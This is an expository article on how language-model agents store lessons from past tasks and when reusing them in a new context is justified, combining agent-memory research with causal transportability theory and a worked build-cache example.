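# Deciding when a lesson an agent learned in one context is safe to reuse in another

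## What agents keep from experience, and what reuse takes for granted

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as clicking a link or running a command, and reading the results. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and using the agent normally does not change them. An agent that spends an hour finding out why a program will not compile therefore has to find out again the next day, unless the answer is saved outside the model. Since 2023, researchers and software companies have built systems to save such answers. The agent writes a note about what it found, and on a later task the software adds the note to the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it acts.

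A lesson is anything an agent stores from past tasks to guide later ones, such as a rule, a note, a procedure or a piece of code. The collection of lessons is the memory store. An agent learns a lesson in one setting, the source context, and may reuse it in another, the target context, which could be a different website, codebase or customer. Reuse can improve an agent's work. When GitHub (2026) compared its Copilot coding agent with and without stored memories, developers accepted 90% of the code changes it proposed with memories and 83% of those it proposed without. But the agent used each memory only in the software project where it had recorded it. It is harder to reuse a lesson in a context the agent had not seen when it recorded the lesson.

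### From a finished task to a line in the prompt

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes the whole cycle in a deliberately simple form. An agent attempts a task on a website, such as finding the date of a customer's first purchase. When it stops, the same language model reads the record of the run under a different prompt and labels it a success or a failure, without an answer key. Another prompt then instructs the model to write at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body of advice, and to avoid advice tied to a particular website or request. The software adds these lessons to the memory store and deletes nothing.

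When the next task arrives, the software turns the wording of the request into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this embedding with that of every earlier request, measuring closeness by the angle between them, and picks the nearest. It then adds the lessons from that earlier task to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, along with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them. The model's weights don't change, so whatever the agent has learned is in the text.

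The search in this design compares one request with another, without examining the two websites or checking whether the advice fits the new page. The agent can still decline to use a lesson, but only after the software has chosen what the model will read. On online-shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory and 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, but only 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise.

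### The forms lessons take

The complete record of each run is the simplest thing to store, but such records are long and, as *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, they mix sound strategy with incidental details of the local environment. Microsoft Research's *From raw interaction to reusable knowledge* describes a memory module called PlugMem, which borrows cognitive science's distinction between remembering events, knowing facts and knowing how to do something, and keeps the facts and the know-how. Most systems distil the record in a similar way, but they differ in what they distil it into.

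*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write notes on its own failures. In one set of experiments, the agent did household chores in a text-only simulation. A simple rule flagged a run as stuck if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote down what had gone wrong and what it should have done, and the next attempt began with that note in the prompt. The agent kept at most three of these notes. Over twelve rounds of retries, it completed 130 of 134 tasks. But each retry repeated the same task in the same rooms, where a note that the spatula is not in the first drawer stays true, so the problem of transfer hardly arises.

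In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) store workflows, each of which describes a goal and the steps that reach it. Each step includes a summary of the page, the reasoning and the action. They prompt the model to remove particulars, so that "dry cat food" becomes a blank for any product name. A workflow can also become part of another, as when one for finding a place by its name became the first part of one for looking up its zip code. They ran the method separately on each website's tasks, which kept each collection of workflows small and relevant. A version that kept learning as it worked through the test tasks scored 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points above the baseline on websites and subject areas that the training examples did not cover.

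In other systems the lesson is code that the agent can run. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. The agent runs a program, reads the errors and revises it, for up to four rounds. A second instance of the model checks whether the program did its job. Programs that pass go into a skill library, a memory store of skills, which are lessons in the form of reusable procedures. The software indexes each program by the embedding of a short description and, for a new task, retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to a rough plan for that task.

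Starting with nothing in a new Minecraft world, the Voyager agent completed each of four new tasks in all three attempts. It needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, compared with 26 to 36 without its library of learned skills. The terrain differs between Minecraft worlds, but a recipe for a shovel works in all of them because the rules of the game are the same. Few settings outside games have rules that are guaranteed to stay the same.

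Several coding agents can now read lessons stored as folders of instructions. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, each folder is a skill, containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The file must include a name and a description, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. At startup the agent loads only the name and description, and it reads the rest once it has decided that the skill applies. One example of a good description in the specification recommends the skill for work with PDF documents, which identifies a topic but not the conditions under which the instructions work. An optional field can list required software or network access, though according to the specification most skills do not need it. People write most of these folders by hand. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) had agents write them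 from an analysis of their own failures. One of the resulting skills makes the agent check, whenever it takes a number from a table, that it has not read the neighbouring cell.

Commercial products in 2026 mostly keep short notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the notes that the coding agent Claude Code writes for itself on topics such as build commands and debugging. Claude Code keeps separate notes for each repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. It loads an index of up to 200 lines at the start of every session and opens longer files as needed.

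GitHub's Copilot stores facts about a repository together with pointers to the lines of code that support them. One such fact is that a version number must match in three named files. Copilot loads the most recent facts, without a similarity search, and the agent is instructed to check the cited lines before relying on a fact. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses these facts only in the repository they came from, but it carries a user's personal preferences into every repository and uses its "best judgment" about whether they still apply.

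### A failed run in a second repository

Suppose a coding agent is working in repository A, where test runs sometimes fail for no visible reason. The agent clears the build cache, which stores compiled files so that the build tool doesn't have to recompile everything, and the next run passes. After this happens several times, the agent writes a lesson: when a test run fails, clear the build cache and run the tests again.

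Now the same agent is working in repository B, and a test run fails. A search for failed test runs finds the lesson from A, because someone saved it as a shared skill or because the agent uses one memory store for everything. If the lesson had been kept in Claude Code's notes for A, it would not have been available in B. The lesson matches the search very closely, but the agent has never worked in B before and does not know why the run failed.

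### True there, relevant here, useful here

Whether to act on the lesson depends on whether it was true in A, whether it is relevant to the situation in B, and whether acting on it in B will help. People tend to conflate these three questions when they talk about a "relevant memory".

The lesson may not hold even in A. The agent saw a run fail, cleared the cache and saw the next run pass. But if the tests sometimes fail at random, the second run would usually have passed without clearing the cache. Liu and colleagues' system addresses this problem by splitting each run into subtasks before the run can change the skill library, and checking whether each subtask's outcome came from the stored skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the signal that reported the result.

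Many systems do less. In ReasoningBank, the model's verdicts on its own shopping runs were right 72.7% of the time. The agent's success rate barely changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, so mistaken verdicts seem to have done little harm there. But even a correct verdict shows only whether the run succeeded, not what made it succeed.

Similarity search is meant to find relevant memories, and it often does. *Jetriever* (2026) concedes that matching by surface wording is hard to beat when the question and the memory share words or name the same things. In its example of failure, an agent could recall a user's nut allergy when the user asked about it, but failed to use it when the user wanted a recipe. A request for a recipe does not resemble a remark about an allergy, even though the allergy should affect which recipe the agent suggests.

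For usefulness, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, offer a definition that makes the gap measurable. Take a memory *m*, a situation *s*, and the set *S* of other memories already in the prompt. The usefulness of *m* is

U(m; s, S) = E[Q | s, S ∪ {m}] − E[Q | s, S]

where Q scores the quality of the agent's decision and E denotes an average. In words, it is how much better the same agent does from the same starting point with the memory than without it. So usefulness belongs to a memory in a situation, for a particular agent, and the same memory can have a different value a moment later.

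Guo and colleagues measured this in the same household simulation that Shinn's group had used, because they could restore an exact state there and replay it both ways. Of 1,041 such comparisons, 86.9% showed no difference. The correlation between a memory's similarity to the current situation and its usefulness was effectively zero (−0.011), and it was negative in one subset of the data and positive in another. A weak correlation is to be expected with so many zeros, but a predictor that used only similarity also did no better than guessing at picking out the useful memories, scoring 0.483 where guessing scores 0.5.

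Similarity was still useful as a first filter. With a tight limit on memory length, the agent completed 57% of tasks when it kept its most recent memories, 66% when it kept those that shared the most words with the situation, and 87% when a separate model picked from the similar ones by predicted usefulness. All these memories came from the agent's history in the task at hand, so the experiment did not test reuse across contexts. If similarity cannot pick out the useful memories even within one task, an agent in repository B has little reason to rely on it.

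Lessons can be true, relevant or useful without being all three, and no search will reveal when this happens. The lesson may be true in A and relevant in B and still not help, if B's run failed because a password had expired. It may even be false in A but useful in B, if A's tests failed at random while B's cache really does go stale. Copilot's check of the cited lines is a real safeguard, but mainly of truth, because it shows that the code still supports the fact and not whether acting on the fact will help. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that even after a successful search, the agent may overlook the record, misread the range of situations in which it is valid, or apply an old strategy where the conditions for it no longer hold.

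### What the agent assumes when it clears the cache

An agent that acts on the lesson in B takes a good deal for granted, usually without any of it appearing in the prompt:

- In A, clearing the cache made the tests pass, and the second run alone would not have done so.
- B has a build cache that can go stale, and stale files cause a fair share of its failures.
- Whatever the remedy depended on in A is present in B too, such as a network connection for downloading components during a full rebuild.
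- The words pick out the same action. Clearing the cache might affect one machine in A and, in B, wipe a cache that a whole team shares.
- A wrong guess costs about as much as before. If a rebuild takes a minute in A and three hours in B, a remedy worth trying in the one may not be worth trying in the other.
- The agent that reads the lesson is enough like the agent that wrote it. A stronger model might have found the real fault without the advice.
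- Nothing that matters has changed since. This applies even in A, where a new build tool could make the lesson obsolete overnight.

A lesson's scope is the set of situations in which it holds, whether or not anyone has written them down. Using the lesson outside that scope is a scope mismatch. In the example, the only condition written in the lesson is a failed test run, which covers far more situations than the agent observed.

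There are five main views of what would justify reuse. On the causal view, reuse requires identifying which mechanisms differ between the two contexts. On the external-validity view, from the social sciences, it requires knowing the conditions that supported the result where it first appeared. On the testing view, a lesson should survive attempts to find cases where it fails before it is stored. On the confinement view, an agent should limit each lesson to the uses in which it has already helped. On the generality view, a lesson can be reused if it is worded broadly enough to apply in the new context. Three questions remain in dispute: how often misapplied lessons do harm, whether agents can tell that a lesson does not fit, and whether lessons about permission and conduct can be reused under the same conditions as lessons about technique.

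## The causal view: reuse needs an account of what differs between contexts

On the causal view, an agent may reuse a lesson in a new context once it, or someone overseeing it, knows which differences between the contexts affect the result, and how. Most differences between two software projects, for example, don't affect whether clearing a build cache will make a failed test run pass. But a single relevant difference can make the fix useless even if the projects are otherwise similar, so overall similarity is not enough to justify reusing it.

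Experiments with agents have produced results of this kind without explaining them. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents carried stored memories from one benchmark to another. Memories from each of three other benchmarks raised success on SWE-bench, where the tasks are faults in real software projects, and lowered it on AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps. The results do not show which parts of the behaviour carried over helped or hurt, so they give little guidance on whether reuse would help on a new benchmark.

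The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a theory of what an explanation must contain. They were writing about medical and social experiments, not software agents. They complain that researchers in those fields "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", meaning that researchers list reasons why a result might fail elsewhere but seldom state what would have to be true for it to hold. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to state those assumptions exactly enough to calculate with them.

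### Graphs, actions and selection nodes

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. A small graph of the failed test run has three nodes: Z, the cause of the failure (a stale cache or something else); X, whether anyone clears the cache; and Y, whether the next run passes. Arrows run from Z and X to Y, and another runs from Z to X if people tend to clear the cache when they suspect it is stale. A missing arrow represents an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

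The theory depends on the distinction between observing an action and carrying it out. P(y | x) is the share of runs that pass among those where somebody cleared the cache. People chose when to clear it, perhaps because they recognised a stale cache, so this share may overstate how well clearing the cache works. P(y | do(x)) is the share that would pass if somebody cleared the cache after every failure, whatever the cause. In the graph, do(x) replaces the mechanism that determines X with a fixed value, which removes every arrow pointing into X. A randomised experiment also removes these arrows, because it assigns the treatment by chance.

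A selection diagram is a causal graph that covers two contexts. Extra nodes labelled S point to the variables whose mechanisms or background factors might differ between the contexts. If stale caches are more common in A than in B, an S node points to Z. If no S node points to Y, whoever drew the diagram has assumed that, for a given cause and a given action, the chance of a pass is the same in both repositories.

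Most of the risk comes from missing selection nodes. Leaving one out is a stronger assumption than including one, as Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues point out in *Variable selection for transportability* (2019). An analyst who knows nothing about how two contexts are related has to attach a selection node to every variable, and then can't learn anything about the target from an experiment in the source.

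### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the theory with the example of a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York City. Researchers can observe people in New York but cannot run a trial there. X is the treatment and Y is the outcome. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York.

Suppose that New Yorkers are older on average, that age affects how people respond to the treatment, and that the cities differ in no other relevant way. With Z as age, the diagram has one selection node, pointing to Z, and the effect in New York is

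P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The method takes the trial's results for each age group and averages them, weighting each group by its share of New York's population. Demographers have reweighted results this way for about a century. The theory adds the conditions under which this is valid. Reweighting by a variable that is merely correlated with age, instead of by age itself, can give the wrong answer.

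Now let Z be skill in the local language. Nobody has recorded age, and skill goes along with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome. The two cities have different levels of skill. If they have the same mix of ages, and New Yorkers simply acquire the language younger, the difference has no bearing on the treatment, and the result from Los Angeles carries over as it stands:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

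Reweighting by skill would introduce an error here. A New Yorker is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level of skill, and the response depends on age, not skill. So the effect at each level of skill differs between the cities even though the overall effect is the same.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's remaining case, Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease, as cholesterol might for a heart drug. The cities, or the same city at two different times, differ in how strongly the marker responds to the treatment. The formula becomes

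P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The trial again supplies the outcome for each level of the marker. Because the treatment changes the marker, each level is now weighted by how common it is among New Yorkers who take the treatment. Ordinary records from New York are enough to find these weights, without a second trial, if no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and the level of the marker. Under that assumption, P*(z | x) equals P*(z | do(x)).

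The age case and the language case can produce exactly the same data. If an analyst has only three columns of numbers, for treatment, outcome and an unlabelled Z, the age graph can generate any pattern that the language graph can. Yet the result should be reweighted by Z under one graph and left alone under the other, and collecting more of the same data would never show which graph is right. The analyst has to know what Z is and why it differs between the cities. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

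### When a formula exists

Formally, a causal effect is transportable under a selection diagram if observations and experiments in the source, together with observations in the target, determine the effect's value in the target in every model that fits the diagram. If two models that fit the diagram produce the same data but give different values for the effect in the target, no calculation from the data can be right for both.

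To look for a formula, Pearl and Bareinboim write the effect in the target as P(y | do(x), s), where s sets the selection nodes to the target context. They then rewrite it with the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule applies only where the graph implies a particular independence between variables. In words, they allow an analyst to:

- drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome;
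- treat an action as a mere observation, when nothing links it to the outcome except its own effect;
- drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

Pearl explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) that the aim is to separate the do-operator from S. The effect is transportable if the rewriting ends in an expression where s appears only in terms that contain no do. A term with a do but no s has the same value in both contexts, so the source experiment supplies it. A term with an s but no do can be estimated by observing the target. The effect in the target can then be calculated from these terms.

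*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that the three rules, together with ordinary probability theory, are complete for effects of the form P*(y | do(x)), meaning that they can be used to derive a formula whenever one exists. The paper also gives an algorithm that either returns the formula or identifies the part of the diagram that rules one out. If the algorithm finds no formula, no other method can find one from the same diagram and the same kinds of data.

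The smallest diagram without a formula has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden factor that affects both, and a selection node pointing to Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that it has no formula by constructing two models that agree on every experiment in the source and every observation in the target. In both models, everyone observed in the target has a good outcome. But if someone gave the treatment to the whole target population, everyone would have a good outcome in one model and only half would in the other.

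A simpler test works for many diagrams. With the arrows into X removed, a set of measured variables is s-admissible if holding X and the set fixed blocks every path from the selection nodes to Y. Fixing a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked there, and fixing the variable opens it. If the treatment does not affect the variables in an s-admissible set, the formula is the one for age, with the whole set in place of Z.

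Age is s-admissible in the first Los Angeles case, and in the language case no variables need to be held fixed. A selection node that points only to X never matters, because an experiment overrides whatever normally decides who gets the treatment. For example, even if people in B clear their caches far more often than people in A, that alone will not change what clearing a cache does.

### The failed run, with numbers

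Suppose clearing the cache raises the chance of a pass by 0.8, compared with rerunning the tests, if the cache was stale. If something else caused the failure, clearing the cache lowers the chance by 0.2, because a full rebuild sometimes fails. Stale caches cause 80% of the failures in A and 10% of those in B.

| Cause of the failure | Effect of clearing the cache | Share of failures in A | Share of failures in B |
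|---|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | +0.8 | 80% | 10% |
| Anything else | −0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| Average effect | | +0.60 | −0.10 |

The average effect in A is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.60, and in B it is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.10. The agent was right about A but would do harm in B, even though clearing a stale cache has the same effect in both. This is the age formula with the cause of the failure in place of age. If *p* is the share of failures due to stale caches, the average effect is *p* − 0.2, so the remedy is worth using as a general rule wherever that share exceeds 20%. An agent that knew this would only need to find out whether B's share is above 20%.

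The agent usually cannot see whether a cache is stale. It sees an error message, which is a proxy for the cause of the failure, as language skill was for age. Suppose the build tool works identically in both repositories, reporting a missing symbol in 90% of failures due to stale caches and 60% of other failures. The agent might then store a narrower lesson, to clear the cache when the error is a missing symbol. In A, six out of seven failures with that message come from a stale cache, and the average effect of clearing it is +0.66. In B, only one in seven does, and the average effect is −0.06, so applying the lesson there makes things slightly worse even when the message matches exactly.

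Reweighting by message barely improves on using A's average effect of +0.60 unadjusted. In A, clearing the cache has an average effect of +0.66 when the message appears and +0.30 when it does not. The message appears in 84% of A's failures but only 63% of B's. If the agent weights A's two effects by B's proportions, it predicts an effect of about +0.53 in B, but the true effect is −0.10.

B's logs could look the same for a different reason. Suppose stale caches cause 80% of failures in B, as in A, but a logging fault cuts off a random quarter of B's logs before the message. The message would again appear in 63% of failures (three quarters of 84%), but the effect of clearing the cache would now be +0.60. Checking about ten failures to see whether the cache was really stale would probably distinguish the two situations, but counting messages for another month would not.

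B might also differ in what happens after the agent acts. If B's network is slow, for example, a full rebuild may often run out of time. Whether the rebuild finishes then corresponds to the biological marker. The agent can use A's experiments to estimate the chance of a pass with and without a finished rebuild, and B's records of earlier rebuilds to estimate how often they finish. Relying on this kind of adjustment has little precedent. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, knew of no published case with a convincing argument that an effect was transportable only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed.

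### Who supplies the diagram

The calculation for B used facts that an agent rarely has. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires an analyst to know, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and that this takes more knowledge than drawing a graph for one population. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, might help when the analyst lacks this knowledge, but an agent new to a repository has hardly any data from it.

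A language model could propose a diagram from its general knowledge, which surely includes the fact that build caches go stale. But the diagram wouldn't show whether a selection node was left out because there was good reason to think a mechanism is the same in both repositories, or because the possibility of a difference never came up. The formula would be equally definite in both cases.

Huitfeldt and colleagues, writing about medicine, doubt that even experts can usually meet the requirement. To use a selection diagram with variables measured before treatment, an analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the two populations, including causes unrelated to how well the treatment works. They imagine a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in the target population, an analyst can't use the diagram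 to make a prediction for that population, but could still carry the result over by assuming only that the size of the effect is stable.

This objection has some force for agents. Tests in B might fail at random more often than in A, which would put a selection node on Y and leave the agent unable to calculate the chance of a pass. But to choose between clearing the cache and trying again, the agent needs only the difference between the two chances. Mehrotra and colleagues show that carrying over a difference can require fewer variables than carrying over the chances themselves. In their invented trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, blood pressure and a gene both affect a patient's risk, but the gene adds the same amount with or without the programme. An analyst therefore needs only blood pressure to carry over the difference in risk, but also needs the gene to carry over the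 risk in each group or the ratio between them.

The saving depends on an assumption about the form of the mechanism, and Mehrotra and colleagues warn that such assumptions can be hard to defend. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might alter the effect of any other. They accept that more effects become transportable if one assumes that certain variables do not interact. The homeopathy example therefore does not refute the theory, but it shows that a formula can be missing because the analyst assumed little, even when the result would have carried over.

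Mehrotra and colleagues advise analysts to start from what causes the outcome, not from the differences between populations that are easiest to see. They simulated a treatment with an average effect of 70 in the source population and 40 in the target, and compared ways of estimating the target effect from the source. The estimates became less precise when they included variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome, and more precise when they included all the causes of the outcome, whether or not those causes differed. For an agent new to B, a list of what makes tests fail there would be more useful than a comparison of programming languages or folder layouts.

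Two contexts may not share a causal graph. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition requires the same variables and arrows in both, although each mechanism can vary freely. They show how to relax this somewhat by starting from the target's graph, but the theory does not cover pairs of contexts in which cause and effect run in opposite directions. If B has no build cache, the lesson refers to nothing there. If B's cache is shared, the same words describe a different action. Bareinboim and Pearl mention research on treatments with several versions, such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day", as a variant of the same problem. A diagram could therefore include the difference, but only if someone had noticed it.

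The best reply to these objections is that failing to find a formula is informative. A formula specifies which quantities an investigator must measure, in which population, and which ones can be ignored. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger examples, two of the variables in the diagram do not need to be measured. In B, the analysis reduces an open-ended worry about unfamiliar code to one number, the share of failures that come from stale caches, and shows that the decision changes at 20%. If nobody can measure that share, partial knowledge may still confine the effect to a range.

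An agent that has worked in many repositories can also combine evidence from them. Pearl objects to averaging studies from different populations, as is usual, and likens it to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He would take from each study only the parts that are transportable to the target. One repository might provide good evidence about stale caches and another about failed rebuilds. Pearl and Bareinboim report that combining sources can sometimes determine an effect that no single source could.

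### Whether a written lesson is an estimate of anything

The formulas require experimental results, but the rule "when a test run fails, clear the cache" includes no success rate, no comparison with simply running the tests again and no breakdown by cause. The agent in A saw only runs that followed a cleared cache, so it never learned the +0.60 in the table. To estimate it, the agent could have chosen at random whether to clear the cache after each failure, checked the cause, and stored the counts with the rule. A ReasoningBank lesson has no dedicated place for such counts.

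Some recent work treats the value of a memory as a causal effect. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) define this value much as *MemCredit* does, by comparing results with and without the memory. However, they write the comparison with do-operators and vary whether the memory is in the store, not whether it is in the prompt. They point out that a memory the search never retrieves cannot affect an answer, so its measured value is zero even if it would have been useful. In tests on long conversation histories, this happened to 54% of the memories needed for an answer in one benchmark and 67% in another. To address this, they reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories, which amounts to a small randomised trial.

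Even a properly estimated effect did not carry over well to new questions. When Behnam and Wang estimated a memory's value for a particular question, they could separate needed from unneeded memories for that question with a score of 0.784, where guessing scores 0.5. When they averaged over questions, the score fell to 0.581. None of the averaging methods they tried correlated above 0.10 with how much a memory contributed to new questions, although even the correct labels reached only 0.286. The causal view would predict this if an average over one set of questions is applied to another without adjustment. But Behnam and Wang's graph describes how a memory affects an answer, and they do not model what differs between questions.

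Srivastava's *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by experimenting on the current question. The model answers it with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The system keeps the memory if it improves the answer and does at least as well as the altered copy. Nothing has to be transported, because the experiment takes place in the target context. But the scoring uses the correct answer, which a deployed agent does not have. In the tests, the system also used labels that marked some memories as harmful.

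In both studies the treatment is the presence of some text in the prompt, whereas in the cache example it is the action that a lesson recommends. The two can have different effects, because the text's effect also depends on how the model responds to it, which is another mechanism that may differ between contexts. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Bareinboim and Pearl, tested models on simple economic decisions described in dozens of different ways, all with the same payoffs. In many cases a model's choices under one description did not reliably predict its choices under another. A full diagram for a stored lesson would therefore need a node for how the agent responds to the lesson, and possibly a selection node pointing to it, even if the agent runs on the same model in both repositories.

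### Selection diagrams and agent memory

No published work appears to apply selection diagrams to the stored lessons of language-model agents, so the treatment of repository B above is an inference from the theory. The closest application, *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025), studies a simpler kind of agent called a bandit, which repeatedly chooses among a set of actions and learns from the rewards. The bandit starts with data from other environments and a selection diagram of how those environments differ from its own. It uses the data to estimate each action's reward, or at least to set an upper limit on it, and then continues to learn by trying actions. Park and Lee prove that its losses from poor choices grow more slowly than the number of choices it makes.

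The program receives a ready-made diagram, and its past experience consists of measurements of named variables. A language-model agent has neither. It would first have to turn its notes into variables and effects, and any mistakes in doing so would pass into the formula. Still, Park and Lee's design shows that an agent can start from transported knowledge and correct it with experience from the target.

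Some agent memory systems use similar vocabulary for something else. *CaSKG* (2026) describes a "counterfactual-causal skill graph", in which the nodes are skills and the arrows show dependencies between them. To test an arrow, the system removes, replaces or reorders the two skills in a written description and assesses whether the procedure still makes sense. When a task arrives, it finds a few relevant skills and follows the arrows to others that the agent will need. Averaged over six models, its success rate in a simulation of household chores was 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for an earlier graph-based method.

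These arrows connect one skill to another, and no node represents a mechanism that might differ between two contexts. An agent could learn from such a graph to stop the build server before clearing the cache, but not whether B's caches go stale. The improvement is evidence that agents benefit from having the right set of skills together, but it doesn't show whether any of those skills suits the target.

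Nobody has yet shown that agents reuse lessons better when they have an account of the relevant differences between contexts. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how agents transfer corrected experience, names this as the next question and outlines an experiment. Agents would receive the same rules in three versions: unchanged, with a general reminder to check the new context, or with conditions, drawn from the source, for when each rule applies. The reminder serves as a control, since any warning might make an agent more cautious. If the conditions themselves help, agents that receive them should conflict with the target's conventions less often than agents that receive only the reminder, while still following the rules that apply.

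## When the differences are only partly known: bounds in place of a yes or no

Often an agent, or the person overseeing it, knows something about how two contexts differ but not enough to calculate how useful a lesson is in the new one. In repository B, for example, the missing-symbol message appears in 63% of failed runs. That could mean stale caches are rare there, or that the logs sometimes lose the message.

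If we can bound the share of messages that the logs lose, we can also bound the effect of clearing the cache. Call that share *q*, and let *p* be the share of B's failures that stale caches cause. Then 0.63 = (1 − q)(0.6 + 0.3p), and the average effect is still p − 0.2.

| Largest share of messages the logs might lose | Share of failures from stale caches | Average effect of clearing the cache |
|---|---|---|
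| 0% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 4% | 10% to 19% | −0.10 to −0.01 |
| 25% | 10% to 80% | −0.10 to +0.60 |
| No limit | 10% to 100% | −0.10 to +0.80 |

If the logs lose at most 4% of messages, clearing the cache does harm across the whole range of possible effects, so the agent should drop the lesson in B even without knowing the exact effect. If the logs might lose 25%, the agent can't tell from the range whether to drop it.

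### Searching for the worst compatible target

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a general method for finding such limits. It needs data from one or more source contexts and a selection diagram, the causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ. It needs no data from the target. A quantity ψ is partially transportable if the source data and the diagram determine a ceiling q_max such that

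E*[ψ] ≤ q_max in every model that fits the source data and the diagram

Here E* is an average in the target. If ψ is 1 when a prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, this average is the error rate, and q_max is the highest error rate the target could produce. Running the same search on −ψ gives a lower bound. More data from the same sources can't bring q_max below the value for the worst compatible model, because that model already reproduces the source data perfectly.

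This is difficult because infinitely many models fit. Suppose X and Y are each on or off, X affects Y, and a hidden factor with any number of values may influence both. Every case still belongs to one of eight types: X is on or off, and Y is always on, always off, the same as X or the opposite of X. A canonical model describes a context by the share of cases of each type, so eight numbers can represent any model of this graph.

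The search then looks for the target shares that make the error as large as possible, under two constraints. The shares in each source must reproduce that source's data, and wherever the diagram has no selection node, the corresponding shares must be equal in source and target. For example, if no node points to Y, the four ways in which Y can respond to X must be equally common in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting ceiling is tight for discrete variables, meaning that no lower ceiling would be valid. A computer can solve the eight-type case exactly. For larger graphs, they replace the mechanisms with neural networks and search by adjusting the networks gradually.

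### Three rules for predicting the same outcome

An artificial example in the same paper compares three rules for predicting an outcome. The outcome depends on ten recorded causes, each on or off, and on a hidden factor that reverses it in 20% of cases. A gauge nearly always shows the hidden factor correctly in the two sources but is no better than a coin toss in the target. The outcome also leaves a trace, which copies the outcome 90% of the time and the gauge the other 10%. The causes occur at different rates in the three contexts.

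| What the rule uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the gauge | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The trace only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule that uses the gauge does best in the sources but fails in the target. Its success in both sources is therefore not much reassurance. Researchers who want predictions to hold when the context changes often recommend relying on the direct causes of the outcome. A rule based on those causes is stable here, but its error is several times that of the rule based on the trace, which is an effect of the outcome. The trace works because the same mechanism produces it in all three contexts.

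This advantage applies to prediction, not action. A useful trace of a stale cache might be that the same tests pass in a fresh copy of the repository, which has no old compiled files. If that trace arises in the same way in B, an agent could use it there to decide when to clear the cache, but producing the trace would not repair anything.

Jalaldoust and colleagues then searched across every target that fits the diagram and put the worst-case error at about 90% with the gauge, 20% with the causes alone and 5% with the trace. A check by hand shows that the first and last figures are too low. If the gauge always shows the opposite of the hidden factor, the rule that uses the gauge is wrong nearly every time. If the gauge always differs from the outcome, the rule that uses the trace is wrong in nearly 10% of cases. The order of the three rules stays the same, but the discrepancy shows a risk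 of approximate searches. If a search misses the worst case, its upper bound on the error is too low, and a rule can look safer than it is.

A test with images gave similar results. The classifier had to tell whether a handwritten digit was five or more, and the digit's colour matched the answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The colours in the target could follow any pattern. Ordinary training produced a worst-case error of about 95%, and two methods designed to withstand changes of context produced 90% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%. Jalaldoust and colleagues reduced the worst-case error to 25% by repeatedly finding the worst target for the current classifier, generating images from it and retraining. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because only their method received the diagram.

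### What a few examples from the target add

A little experience in the target can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025), the learner has plenty of source data and a handful of labelled examples from the target. In one illustration, the outcome in the source is the first of three digits minus the second, with some noise, while in the target it is the third minus the second. The subtraction carries over even if no statistical relationship between the digits and the outcome does.

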